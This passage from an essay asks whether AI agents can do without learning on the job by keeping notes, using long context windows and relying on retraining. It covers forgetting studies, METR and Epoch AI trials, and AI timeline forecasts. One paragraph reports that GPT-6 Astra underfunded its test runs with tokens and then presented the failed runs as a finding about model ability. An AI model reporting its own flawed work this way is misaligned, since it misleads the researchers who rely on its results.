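Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found a rate in the same range for aircraft, using Lockheed's labour figures for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took about 226,000 hours of direct labour, roughly a sixth of what the first had taken. After orders collapsed in a recession, the hours per plane began to rise again. Yearly output over the whole period varied between 4 and 42 planes.

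An ordinary learning curve cannot produce that rise, because it depends on the number of planes already built, which only goes up. When Benkard allowed experience to fade, the model fitted both the fall and the rise, with 96% of experience surviving each month.

| Loss per month | Where the rate comes from | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, highest | 3% |
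| 15% | Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, lowest | 14% |
| 6% | Shipyards, Hidalgo's version of Thompson, highest | 48% |
| 4% | Aircraft, Benkard | 61% |
| 3% | Shipyards, Hidalgo's version of Thompson, lowest | 69% |
| 0% | Shipyards, the possibility Thompson leaves open | 100% |

Losing even 4% of its experience a month would matter a lot to a manufacturer. By Benkard's estimates, doubling a factory's experience cuts the labour per plane by 35% to 40%. By the same formula, a year without building anything would raise the labour per plane by 36% to 43%. The loss would also limit how much experience a factory could build up. A factory that finishes two planes a month would stop gaining at 50 planes' worth of experience (2/0.04), because it would then lose two planes' worth each month.

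Lockheed's union agreement may have made the forgetting worse. Senior workers could move into better jobs that opened up and take junior colleagues' jobs during layoffs. A single vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, each putting someone into unfamiliar work. When the plant introduced a version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, only about 70% of the experience carried over. Executives told Benkard that they avoided even changes meant to improve efficiency, because these upset workers' routines.

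His data cover planes and not people, so he could not separate knowledge that workers forgot from knowledge lost when workers left. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes research that offers another explanation for the extra hours. Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski pointed to parts shortages, strikes, and airlines that demanded spare parts for grounded planes, which led mechanics to take parts out of unfinished planes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. When the model included these factors, forgetting explained much less of Lockheed's rising costs, though the researchers had to estimate its parts shortages indirectly.

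Strikes were a natural test of whether firms keep knowledge when workers leave, because they took the ordinary workers off the production line. Costs rose a little around each strike and soon returned to normal. Clement reports that supervisors and managers kept the line going during the strikes. The firms may not have forgotten much, but the knowledge seems to have survived partly in managers' heads, so this is weaker support for the view that documents are enough.

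Taken together, I would not put much weight on any one of these rates.

Estimates of how much knowledge the shipyards lost range from nearly all of it within a year to none, even though they are based on the same ships. The comparison is simpler for AI because a notes file does not fade when nobody uses it, although it can go out of date, as a person's memory can.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

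Experience that workers gain at one firm can also fail to help them at another. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied 203 heart surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in the mid-1990s. Many of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital in the same period. Using data on 38,577 operations, the study compared patient death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients had been.

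Surgeons got better results at a hospital when they had recently done more operations there. Extra operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. If the skill had been entirely in the surgeon, practice at any hospital should have helped equally.

Huckman and Pisano had some preliminary evidence that familiarity with a hospital's own staff and equipment was the reason. A nurse who has worked with the same surgeon fifty times hands over the right instrument before the surgeon asks. Part of that skill is the nurse's, so the surgeon loses it when he or she operates at another hospital. Another possibility is that hospitals send more patients to surgeons who are already doing well there, in which case good results would lead to more operations as well as the other way round.

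*Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a later study of 71 heart surgeons, had similar results. It covers more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new kind of operation became available. Experience with that operation helped more than experience with related ones, and its benefit was also more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained it.

Both sides of the argument over whether AI needs to learn on the job can use these results. They suggest that broad skill is not enough even for a highly trained expert, which counts against expecting a frozen model's general training to make up for its lack of local experience. But the surgeons lacked knowledge of the second hospital, and a company's notes are meant to supply that kind of local knowledge. The difficulty is that some of it has never been written down, such as how the nurse knows when to reach for the clamp.

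### Fifty days of notes

An AI agent does not resign, and any number of copies can share one store of notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* uses rough arithmetic to argue that there is enough room for the notes.

The estimate assumes a context window of a million tokens, with half reserved for the current task and half for short memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the memory half in 50 days. The author considers this rate pessimistic because most memories could just point to the document that holds the details.

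Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, made a similar calculation in 2025 for a much larger window. At 30,000 tokens a day, 15 million tokens last 500 days, which he thought was more than enough time to get from the first day in a job to knowing what one is doing. That division is right too. But the two calculations count different things, and changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

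| What goes into the context | Tokens a day | Space | Time until full |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay's memories | 10,000 | 500,000 | 50 days |
| The same, with shorter notes | 1,000 | 500,000 | 500 days |
| Memories from ten copies | 100,000 | 500,000 | 5 days |
| Nesov's observations | 30,000 | 15 million | 500 days |
| Everything the essay's agent handles | 5 million | 15 million | 3 days |

The last row follows from the essay's figure of 500,000 tokens for each task. Somebody would therefore have to choose what to keep to cover Nesov's 500 days, as with the essay's 50 days, though less strictly. Nesov also said the work would have to be mostly text. If it were recorded as screenshots, 15 million tokens would cover less than one working day by Epoch AI's estimate.

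Neither calculation includes the extra space needed when copies share notes. Ten copies fill the space ten times as fast unless they mostly learn the same things. A large insurer might run hundreds, so nearly all of their notes would have to go into searchable documents, where an agent may fail to find them. Some notes should not be shared at all, such as what one customer told the company in confidence about another.

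Over the essay's 50 days, the agent also rereads its notes at the start of each of its 500 tasks. The notes average about 250,000 tokens, so it reads roughly 125 million tokens in total to make use of half a million. Companies can reduce the cost by storing the results of the model's first pass over the notes, but every new line changes part of the stored results.

A model may not be able to use that much text. Someone replied to Nesov that useful recall probably stopped at a few hundred thousand tokens, whatever the advertised limit. Nesov did not claim otherwise for the models of 2025, but he expected hardware to make longer windows practical. Most models ran on systems with about one terabyte of fast memory, while the newest systems had 14 and those due in 2028 would have 147. He also thought a model would not need perfect recall. It would only have to do as well as a person who read a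 book a year ago and has kept the skills but forgotten the words. That standard is reasonable but hard for a context window to meet, because having the words in context does not guarantee that the model has the skill.

### What a new model inherits

In the essay's example, a new model arrives after 50 days, condenses the old notes and perhaps gains another 50 days. With the same window and rate of note-taking, it would have to condense the notes to nothing to gain that much time. The essay relies on a longer window to make up the difference. Without one, a company could still keep going indefinitely by taking notes at half the rate. If each new model condenses the notes from 500,000 tokens to 250,000, that leaves room for 5,000 more a day until the next model arrives.

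However, old notes get shorter with each new model. After five new models, a note from the first period would be a thirty-second of its original length. Guo and colleagues found that models which rewrote expert instructions tended to drop the points they would not have generated themselves, so the most unusual and most local lessons may be lost first. Keeping the original notes on disk would let a later model consult them, though it would need some reason to do so.

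Tablan and colleagues found that notes do pass between models. But a new model replaces every copy of the old one at once, which hardly ever happens to a human department. Nelson and Winter's new handler learns her part because the colleagues around her still know theirs. If all the agents change at once, none is left to show how the old ones interpreted an ambiguous instruction. Given the same notes, the old model may have applied "check with legal" to every disputed claim, and the new one may apply it only to those that have reached a court, which changes the routine. A careful company would run both models on old claims for a while and look at where they disagree.

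### Whether retraining gives the argument away

A new model has new weights, so if AI systems get better at their jobs largely because developers replace them every few months, it might seem that the weights have to change after all.

That depends on what the new model learned in training. Suppose it is better at mathematics and at reading long documents, but was trained on nothing from the insurer. It may handle claims better because it understands the old notes better. It still gets the insurer's knowledge from text, so the claim that AI need not learn a particular job into its weights still stands.

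If the developer trains the new model on records of the insurer's claims, however, the system does learn from its work through changes to its weights, after a delay of some months. The customer support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied learned from past chats in this way. The essay concedes in a footnote that if the gap between models shrank to a day or an hour, the process would in practice be the same as continual learning.

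So periodic retraining is compatible with the narrow form of the argument, in which a model's weights stay fixed between releases and the job's details stay in the notes. But it counts against the view that today's weights would be enough indefinitely.

The delay matters most where things change quickly. If a new type of fraud appears in May and the next model arrives in August, the agent has to rely on notes until then. For most fraud, notes are probably enough, because an investigator can describe the trick in a paragraph.

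### Knowledge that never reaches the developer

Much of what a firm knows will never enter a developer's training data. Contracts commonly bar developers from training on business customers' data, and an insurer would not want its rivals to use a model that had learned how that insurer spots fraud. Future models can learn public knowledge about insurance in training, but not the habits of one claims department.

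Little is lost when facts and rules, such as the limit on what junior staff may pay, are kept in notes. The problem is knowledge that is both private and hard to write down, such as how a particular broker words a doubtful claim. The notes will not contain it, and the next general model will not have been trained on the broker's letters.

Besides showing the agent a large sample of past letters, the insurer could train a private copy of a model on its own records. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that this is probably not worth the trouble for most uses. The company has to repeat the training whenever a better general model comes out. A private copy is also more expensive to run, because a provider can serve many customers together only if they all use the same weights.

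These objections are about cost, so cheaper training would weaken them. They are still a reason to keep the records rather than the trained weights. Weights fitted to one model are usually useless to its successor, but any later model can read or train on ten years of letters, provided the insurer has also recorded how each claim turned out.

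## How much familiarity with a workplace is worth

Few employers expect a new hire who has read the firm's documents to soon work about as well as a colleague with ten years' experience, as would happen if the documents held nearly everything the job requires. They assume that the new hire will be of limited use for some months, and if asked why, they tend to say that the person lacks "context", which can mean facts in a file, habits that nobody has written down, or plain skill. A model can read the files in minutes, so it matters a good deal how much of the newcomer's handicap comes from not having read them.

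### The codebase as a memory

In February 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued about this with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel returned to the example of his video editors and asked when a model could pick up the skill an editor has after six months. Amodei thought a capable enough model could do the job by using a computer. It would study earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people say about the show online, and ask Patel and his staff questions.

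Patel replied that he still hired people even for text-only tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. As in 2025, his reason was that he could not help a model get better at the work the way he would help an employee.

Amodei pointed to programming, where some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code. Unfamiliarity with the customer's code was not one of the main complaints he saw about the company's coding agent. Patel suggested that programmers already have an external memory in the codebase (all of a project's source code). He thought this was why coding had advanced so fast, and that few other jobs had anything like it. Amodei answered that this supported his own view. If a new programmer needs six months to understand the code, and a model gets what it needs by reading the code into its context window, then reading has replaced six months of learning on the job.

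In his explanation, Patel implicitly concedes that a good written record can substitute for experience in at least one large and well-paid occupation. He disputes how many other occupations resemble it, which matters for the weak conclusion, the one about most economic work.

Amodei's answer holds only where the text contains what a worker would have learned in those six months, and he did not show that it does for video editing. He also described in-context learning as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job. He estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, well short of six months. He expected some gaps to remain, but thought that broad training and in-context learning would be enough to earn AI companies trillions of dollars. So he too defended the weak conclusion and left the strong one open.

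Earlier in the interview, Patel made a better argument against relying on documents. An AI system can read a company's whole message history and all its files in minutes, so it should be much easier to hire than a person, yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year. Amodei blamed much of the delay in adopting AI on legal reviews, security checks and managers who have to persuade other managers. Both explanations could be partly right, and the wage total doesn't measure how much a worker who has read everything still lacks.

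### Contractors and maintainers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared how long two groups of people took to resolve the same issues (requests for a repair or a small change) in its own code repository. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, its March 2025 paper, reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that rate, a repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours.

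The contractors could read the same code as the maintainers, but access to the code did not make up for being unfamiliar with it. However, METR tried only a handful of issues in one organisation's code, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers. METR also measured the contractors when they knew the code least, and one who stayed for a month might have closed most of the gap.

The ratio is probably too pessimistic for AI, since much of a contractor's time presumably goes on reading and finding the right file, which a model can do quickly. Information missing from the codebase is harder for a model to recover. The code shows what a program does, but often not why the developers rejected the obvious alternative, which part they plan to replace next month, or which changes they will refuse to accept.

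METR also gave the issues to AI agents, whose successes and failures matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. This matters for interpreting METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours, based on contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to longer tasks, which METR did not test, a maintainer would finish an eight-hour contractor task in 27 to 96 minutes. The model would then be a very good substitute for a temporary worker, but a less impressive one for someone who has maintained the code for years.

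### Developers working on their own projects

METR's next study, published in July 2025, involved developers who knew their code well. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

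Patel brought up this trial with Amodei and loosely described it as a fall in how much work the developers got merged into their projects, but it measured how long tasks took. METR's list of likely causes included the developers' familiarity with the code, which left the AI little to add, and unwritten knowledge about the projects that the models lacked. The slowdown tended to be larger on tasks the developers knew well.

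The result is now out of date because the developers mostly used models from early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates are statistically consistent with AI making no difference. Both also probably understate the speedup, since many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thought this made the data unreliable and decided to change the design, though it thought AI was probably speeding developers up by then. Amodei guessed in February 2026 that coding models sped up work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% half a year earlier.

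The returning developers had newer models, better tools and more practice in using them. If the change among these developers is real, a model's lack of familiarity with a project seems to have become less of a handicap without any learning on the job, which favours Amodei's side. However, the developers could still tell the AI whatever the files left out. The trials measured what AI adds to the work of long-serving developers, and an employer who replaced them would lose this source of information.

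### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models without such a colleague at hand. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how one of its researchers tried to hand over some of his regular tasks to the agents of early 2026, which failed all of them. In October the group gave six newer models 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new hire, one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

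Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. Epoch tested newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

This may be weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that a well-briefed model can do without experience, because the failures don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with the workplace. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in October in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. No document about Epoch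 would have prevented this mistake, but a careful researcher would have caught it in their first week at any institute.

Another failure is closer to what Patel worries about. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but didn't pick up the pattern from them. It produced a chart so crowded that it communicated very little, while a designer at Epoch made a clean and simple one. Saved examples are supposed to convey the tacit knowledge that people can't put into rules, so this is a weakness in the case for documents, although one bad chart doesn't show how common such failures are.

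In November the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the main findings. Most of this looks like poor judgement, but some of it may be a lack of context, since which finding matters most depends partly on what Epoch's readers already know. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could do more harm over time than any single mistake, because an agent that cannot see why a colleague's chart is better will not write a useful note about it. It then depends on someone else to point out the difference.

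Epoch did not test how a good researcher from another institute would score with the same files, on their first day and with one attempt at each task. That comparison would separate context from skill. If the researcher scored about 80%, most of what Fable 5.2 lacks would be familiarity with Epoch, whereas a score of nearly 100% would mean the model lacks something else. The tests also allow only one attempt, but new employees usually learn a firm's standards by having their first drafts sent back. A model with a notes file could use such corrections too, so the tests provide little evidence of how much a new employee or the model would improve by the tenth draft.

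Fable 5.2 scored 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1. If the two rounds are comparable, the improvement took about six weeks and came from replacing the model, not from any experience at Epoch. An employer can't count on a new model doing better, though, since GPT-6.2 Astra's average was no higher than its predecessor's. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

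### OpenAI's agents on research tasks

OpenAI has far more cases to draw on, because its researchers use agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those on inference code, the software that runs finished models for users.

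Patel's explanation of why coding advanced fastest does not fit these figures very well. Inference code is part of a codebase like any other code, so the agents should have had the external memory that he thinks explains coding's faster progress. Yet they did much better at monitoring training runs, which mostly involves noticing when something has gone wrong. The most likely explanation is that inference code is hard, since it has to be fast as well as correct and a small change can have effects far away. But the agents may also have lacked unwritten knowledge that only a few engineers have. It is impossible to separate these two explanations using success rates alone.

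OpenAI explained how it counts successes in an earlier report in the same series, published in September. An AI agent judges each session, and the company leaves out those with an unclear outcome. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably keep the least promising ones for themselves. According to the September report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The report does not say what background documents the agents received.

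OpenAI has the records of these sessions and could sort them by what researchers did when they stepped in, which would be the most useful thing to know. Better documentation could make stepping in unnecessary if researchers mostly supplied facts, such as which dataset the team had stopped trusting, but it would not help much if they mostly stopped the agent from pursuing bad ideas.

The September report has one piece of evidence that comes close to a test of familiarity. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that would not run. Newcomers typically ask experienced staff about such problems, and no public text covers the company's internal systems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked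 these questions instead. Colleagues said that agents were excellent at this kind of troubleshooting.

So agents seem to have replaced some of the help that people used to get from experienced colleagues. But OpenAI may train its models on its own code and internal documents. If so, some of the agents' local knowledge is in their weights, and the decline of office hours is weaker evidence of what a frozen model can do with documents alone.

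### Which other jobs keep such a record

Most office work leaves a poorer record than software development does, even when the task is small. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why no AI system handled the ordinary emails that one of its researchers received. Replying to an offer of a chat about a job requires knowing whether the researcher is interested and when he is free, and following up on a project requires knowing what was said in an earlier conversation. A model could write any of these responses in seconds if it had that information, but most of it was in somebody's head.

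Programmers did not set out to keep such good records for AI. They work in teams on text that breaks easily, so they use software that stores every change with its date and author, often with a line about the reason. Reviewers' objections stay attached to the change that provoked them, and automated tests show whether the program still runs. A typical record in other kinds of work has larger gaps:

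| Work | What the record usually holds | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Every change, many of the reasons, test results | Future plans, and ideas that developers dropped in conversation |
| Customer support by chat | Nearly the whole exchange, and often its outcome | What the customer did afterwards |
| Insurance claims | Letters, photographs, payments | Why a handler became suspicious, and which rejections were wrong |
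| Video editing | The footage and the finished film | Why the editor made each cut |
| Negotiation | Drafts and the signed contract | How far each side would have gone |

Chat support comes closest to having a full written record of the work, which helps to explain why an assistant trained on past chats could bring new workers up to speed so quickly in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Parts of accounting and law are also well documented, because accountants keep the invoice behind each entry and appeal courts publish their reasons at length. But those records are of finished work and rarely include the drafts that a partner rejected.

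Storing information is the easy part for a firm that wants to catch up. It could record meetings and calls, keep drafts with the reviewer's comments, and note months later how each decision turned out. Most firms neglect to record outcomes, and without them an agent can't tell good precedents from bad ones. If Patel kept each rough cut with the final version, a model would have a few hundred examples of his taste, though not the reasons for it. An agent could also ask for what is missing, as Amodei suggested. Ten minutes of questions to the person who runs a project might help it more than another thousand pages of old email.

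Staff may object to being recorded, with good reason. People talk less freely when a machine is taking notes, and some of what they know about customers or colleagues should not go into a file that every agent can search. A worker who suspects the firm will use the recording to train a replacement also has little incentive to be thorough. The most complete records may therefore come from work agents do themselves, since the software that runs them can log every step.

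Logs only help if someone keeps them where others can find them. When a researcher at OpenAI posted a question in the help channel, the answer stayed there for the next person who had the same problem. If the researcher now asks an agent in a private session, the answer may disappear when the session ends.

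## What the argument implies for forecasts of AI

Forecasters who agree about what today's models can do may still disagree by ten years about when AI will transform the economy, and one of the main reasons is that they differ on whether AI needs to learn on the job. If notes, long context windows and regular new releases can replace that learning, forecasters have no reason to expect a delay just because models don't update their weights at work. They can then extend the trend in abilities that are already improving, such as using a computer reliably.

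If these workarounds are not enough, AI needs a method for learning on the job that nobody has found yet. Forecasters have no trend to extend, so any date for its discovery is largely a guess. If a company did find it, someone who expected transformative AI in the 2030s mainly because the method was missing would have to choose a much earlier date.

A third group, which now includes Patel, thinks frozen models only need to become good enough at AI research, and that they will then develop models that can learn other occupations.

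### Patel's forecast of June 2025 and the replies

In his first essay on the subject, published in June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He also gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do a small firm's taxes from start to finish, a job that takes a manager a week. Much of the gap between the two dates presumably reflects the difficulty of learning on the job. He had no method in mind when he chose 2032, but he thought a lot could happen in seven years, since OpenAI had released GPT-1 only seven years earlier.

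Patel thought that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped at once. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that companies could automate such work within five years even if progress stopped, because it was easy enough to collect data on each task. Bricken was relying on further training for each kind of job, so he and Patel were not really disagreeing about notes. Patel's figure applies to the models of mid-2025, and a halt today would leave employers with much better ones.

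Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* reprints a detailed reply by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Kokotajlo gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. He expected AI to automate programming first, which would speed up research on everything else and bring an advance that seemed likely in 2032 years earlier. In the scenario, developers retrain the model every week, partly on records of its own work, then every day, and later find a more elegant method.

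Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel about the rough date and doubted that AI would automate much white-collar work without further progress. But he thought the missing ability was a matter of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. He thought AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but that both weaknesses were shrinking.

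Greenblatt also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as people. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected developers to soon use 10²⁷ for a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as much per operation as a person would be vastly superhuman almost immediately. So human-like learning is unlikely to appear as a modest improvement to an office assistant, unless it needs far more computing than a brain does.

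Mowshowitz objected that models stuck at the level of 2025 would still transform the economy, because companies would reorganise work around what the models could do. For example, even if an insurer never found an AI system that could replace a claims handler, it could divide the handler's work so that a frozen model did most of it.

Patel was more sceptical by the end of the year. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He called it "super implausible" that automated researchers would solve the problem first, since they would lack learning abilities that children have.

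A commenter defending "AI 2027" replied that such researchers would not need those abilities, only the ability to speed up ordinary research, doing 5 to 15 years' worth in one to three years. The commenter also suggested that a large group of agents could learn even if no single agent did. The group would notice which skill it lacked, build practice tasks and retrain its models. It might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but tens of thousands of copies could collect it. The agents would organise this learning themselves, and it would take place in the models' weights. This method would not work for rare events such as winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times.

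### Two arguments that existing methods may be enough

In their February 2026 interview, Patel also asked Dario Amodei when AI would be able to edit video as well as a human editor with six months in the job, which Patel had forecast for 2032. Amodei's hunch, which he called more like 50/50, was one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029. He thought training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for this. Separately, he saw a good chance that AI companies would solve continual learning within a year or two.

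Amodei's date could therefore turn out right whether AI manages with notes or learns in its weights, and the arrival of a good AI editor in 2028 wouldn't by itself show which had happened. Amodei also runs a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. But he did name an ability that observers could check, which was using a computer reliably. Scores on OSWorld, which tests this, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

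Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, made a different argument in September 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that learns continuously, so no current model qualifies. When he was planning a home server that summer, Claude based its advice on memory prices from before its training ended in January. Prices had since risen steeply, but Claude kept telling him to wait for them to fall.

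Thompson then considered whether the harness might qualify instead. Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic released in early 2025, writes many notes in text files for the model to read later. Thompson calls this a crude form of memory that simulates continuous learning while the model remains frozen. He doesn't count it as real continuous learning, but says this may not matter, because people also made their greatest progress by writing things down. Evolution takes millennia and speech loses a lot, whereas writing let people build on what others had learned.

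This is the argument from human practice applied to a whole civilisation, and it has the same weakness, since every generation that inherited books also spent years learning from them. The home server example also suggests that notes may not be enough. A current price list would have corrected Claude's figures, but Claude's expectation that prices would soon fall probably came from its training, and one note might not change it. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general form of this objection in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations of the world. They have founded a company to build agents that do so.

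Reece (2026), a blogger who shares Thompson's definition, finds the memory of his AI tools "almost indistinguishable from learning". His coding agent's memory folder holds 7 megabytes of text, or about 1.75 million tokens at four characters per token. That is too much for a one-million-token context window, so the agent probably has to choose which notes to open.

### What changed in November 2026

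In November 2026, several forecasters chose much earlier dates, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

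The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", had published forecasts only three months earlier. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland's median date was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029.

After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their fastest model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

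METR's report was the largest reason for the change. The group also extended trends in the models' research judgement, in how much faster staff say AI makes them, and in the share of Anthropic's research that AI handles. None of these trends measures whether a model learns from its work. AI that could do every office job would have to adapt to each workplace, so the forecast implies that automated researchers will soon develop any means of adapting that models still lack.

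Patel's reasons were similar. He cited METR's estimate, and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. He was even more impressed that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He accepted that models showed little sign of being able to ask profound new questions, but they had solved the problem without that ability. He thinks AI research needs it even less than mathematics does, since AI companies mainly want training methods that work, and they can test them quickly.

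Patel no longer thinks that models need a child's learning abilities to do AI research. In his replies to critics later in November, he predicted that automated research would produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

Both changes were based on faster research, not on better workarounds or a new way of learning in the weights. Patel's was also based on results in fields where a computer can check the answer. Still, the changes indirectly support the argument from human practice. The agents that sped up research at Anthropic presumably worked with fixed weights between releases, using notes and tools. If that is enough to automate AI research, it could be enough to transform the economy, even if most other jobs require learning in the weights. But as with OpenAI's agents, some knowledge of the job may already have been in the weights.

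In December 2025 Patel thought human-level continual learning might be five to ten years away. One year has since passed, and at twice the pace the remaining four to nine years of work would take two to four and a half years. This rough calculation puts the discovery between late 2028 and mid-2031, even if research speeds up no further.

This assumes that research on learning on the job speeds up as much as other AI research, which is doubtful because METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answered, argued that deciding what to measure is most of the work. Researchers can quickly check whether a new method makes a model better at predicting text, but they need six months to find out whether it makes the model a better colleague after six months on the job. Patel suggested using quicker tests, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never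 seen.

Others doubt that faster research will change so much. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Patel (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo and gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

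The table compares five forecasts of roughly the same thing, AI that can do office work as well as people can.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | 50% by 2032 | The main obstacle |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | 50% by the end of 2028 | Automated research will provide it |
| February 2026 | Amodei | About 50% by 2027 to 2029 | Perhaps unnecessary |
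| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 | Not forecast separately |
| November 2026 | Patel | By 2030 | Automated research will provide it |

### Observations that would favour each side

Some evidence could still separate these views, even if AI research keeps getting faster.

| Observation | If notes are enough | If AI must learn in its weights |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does one job for six months with fixed weights | It keeps improving, even on new kinds of case | It improves for a few weeks and then stops |
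| A second agent has the same notes but also trains on its work | It does about as well as the first | It pulls steadily ahead |
| A company releases a model that updates its weights at work | Customers with good notes notice little difference | The model is suddenly much more valuable |
| Firms replace whole jobs with AI | This includes jobs with poor written records | This happens mainly where records are nearly complete |

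The six-month test would be the most informative, but it would be awkward to run. Developers release new models so often that the employer would have to keep using an outdated one. To measure how much the agent's notes help, the employer would also need to run a second copy of the agent and wipe its notes after every case. It would also need a person to start the same job on the same day, for comparison.

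The Continual-ARC experiment is a small version of this test. Agents solve grid puzzles that return later with new inputs. Wrong answers and demonstrations use up a budget, so an agent with good notes should use less of it when a puzzle returns. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that the notes three agents chose to keep saved almost none of the budget. One agent's notes reached the model nearly every time a puzzle returned, but they contained only general advice. When the researchers told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, the agents saved 17% to 62% of the budget that learning could save. A frozen model with notes could therefore improve, but it had to be told what to keep. If newer models began to choose well by themselves what to write down, that would favour the workarounds.

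The comparison in the table's second row already has a partial result. The models that Engram trained to use notes did better than leading models given the same notes, so greater general capability did not make up for the lack of this training. But the benefit persisted when the notes changed, so a developer could perhaps teach this skill once before release and keep the weights fixed on the job.

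The third position also implies that automated AI research should come first, and that AI able to learn a job like Patel's video editing should follow within a year or so. If AI is doing nearly all AI research by the end of 2027 and Patel still needs human editors in 2030, the missing ability was harder to find than he now expects.
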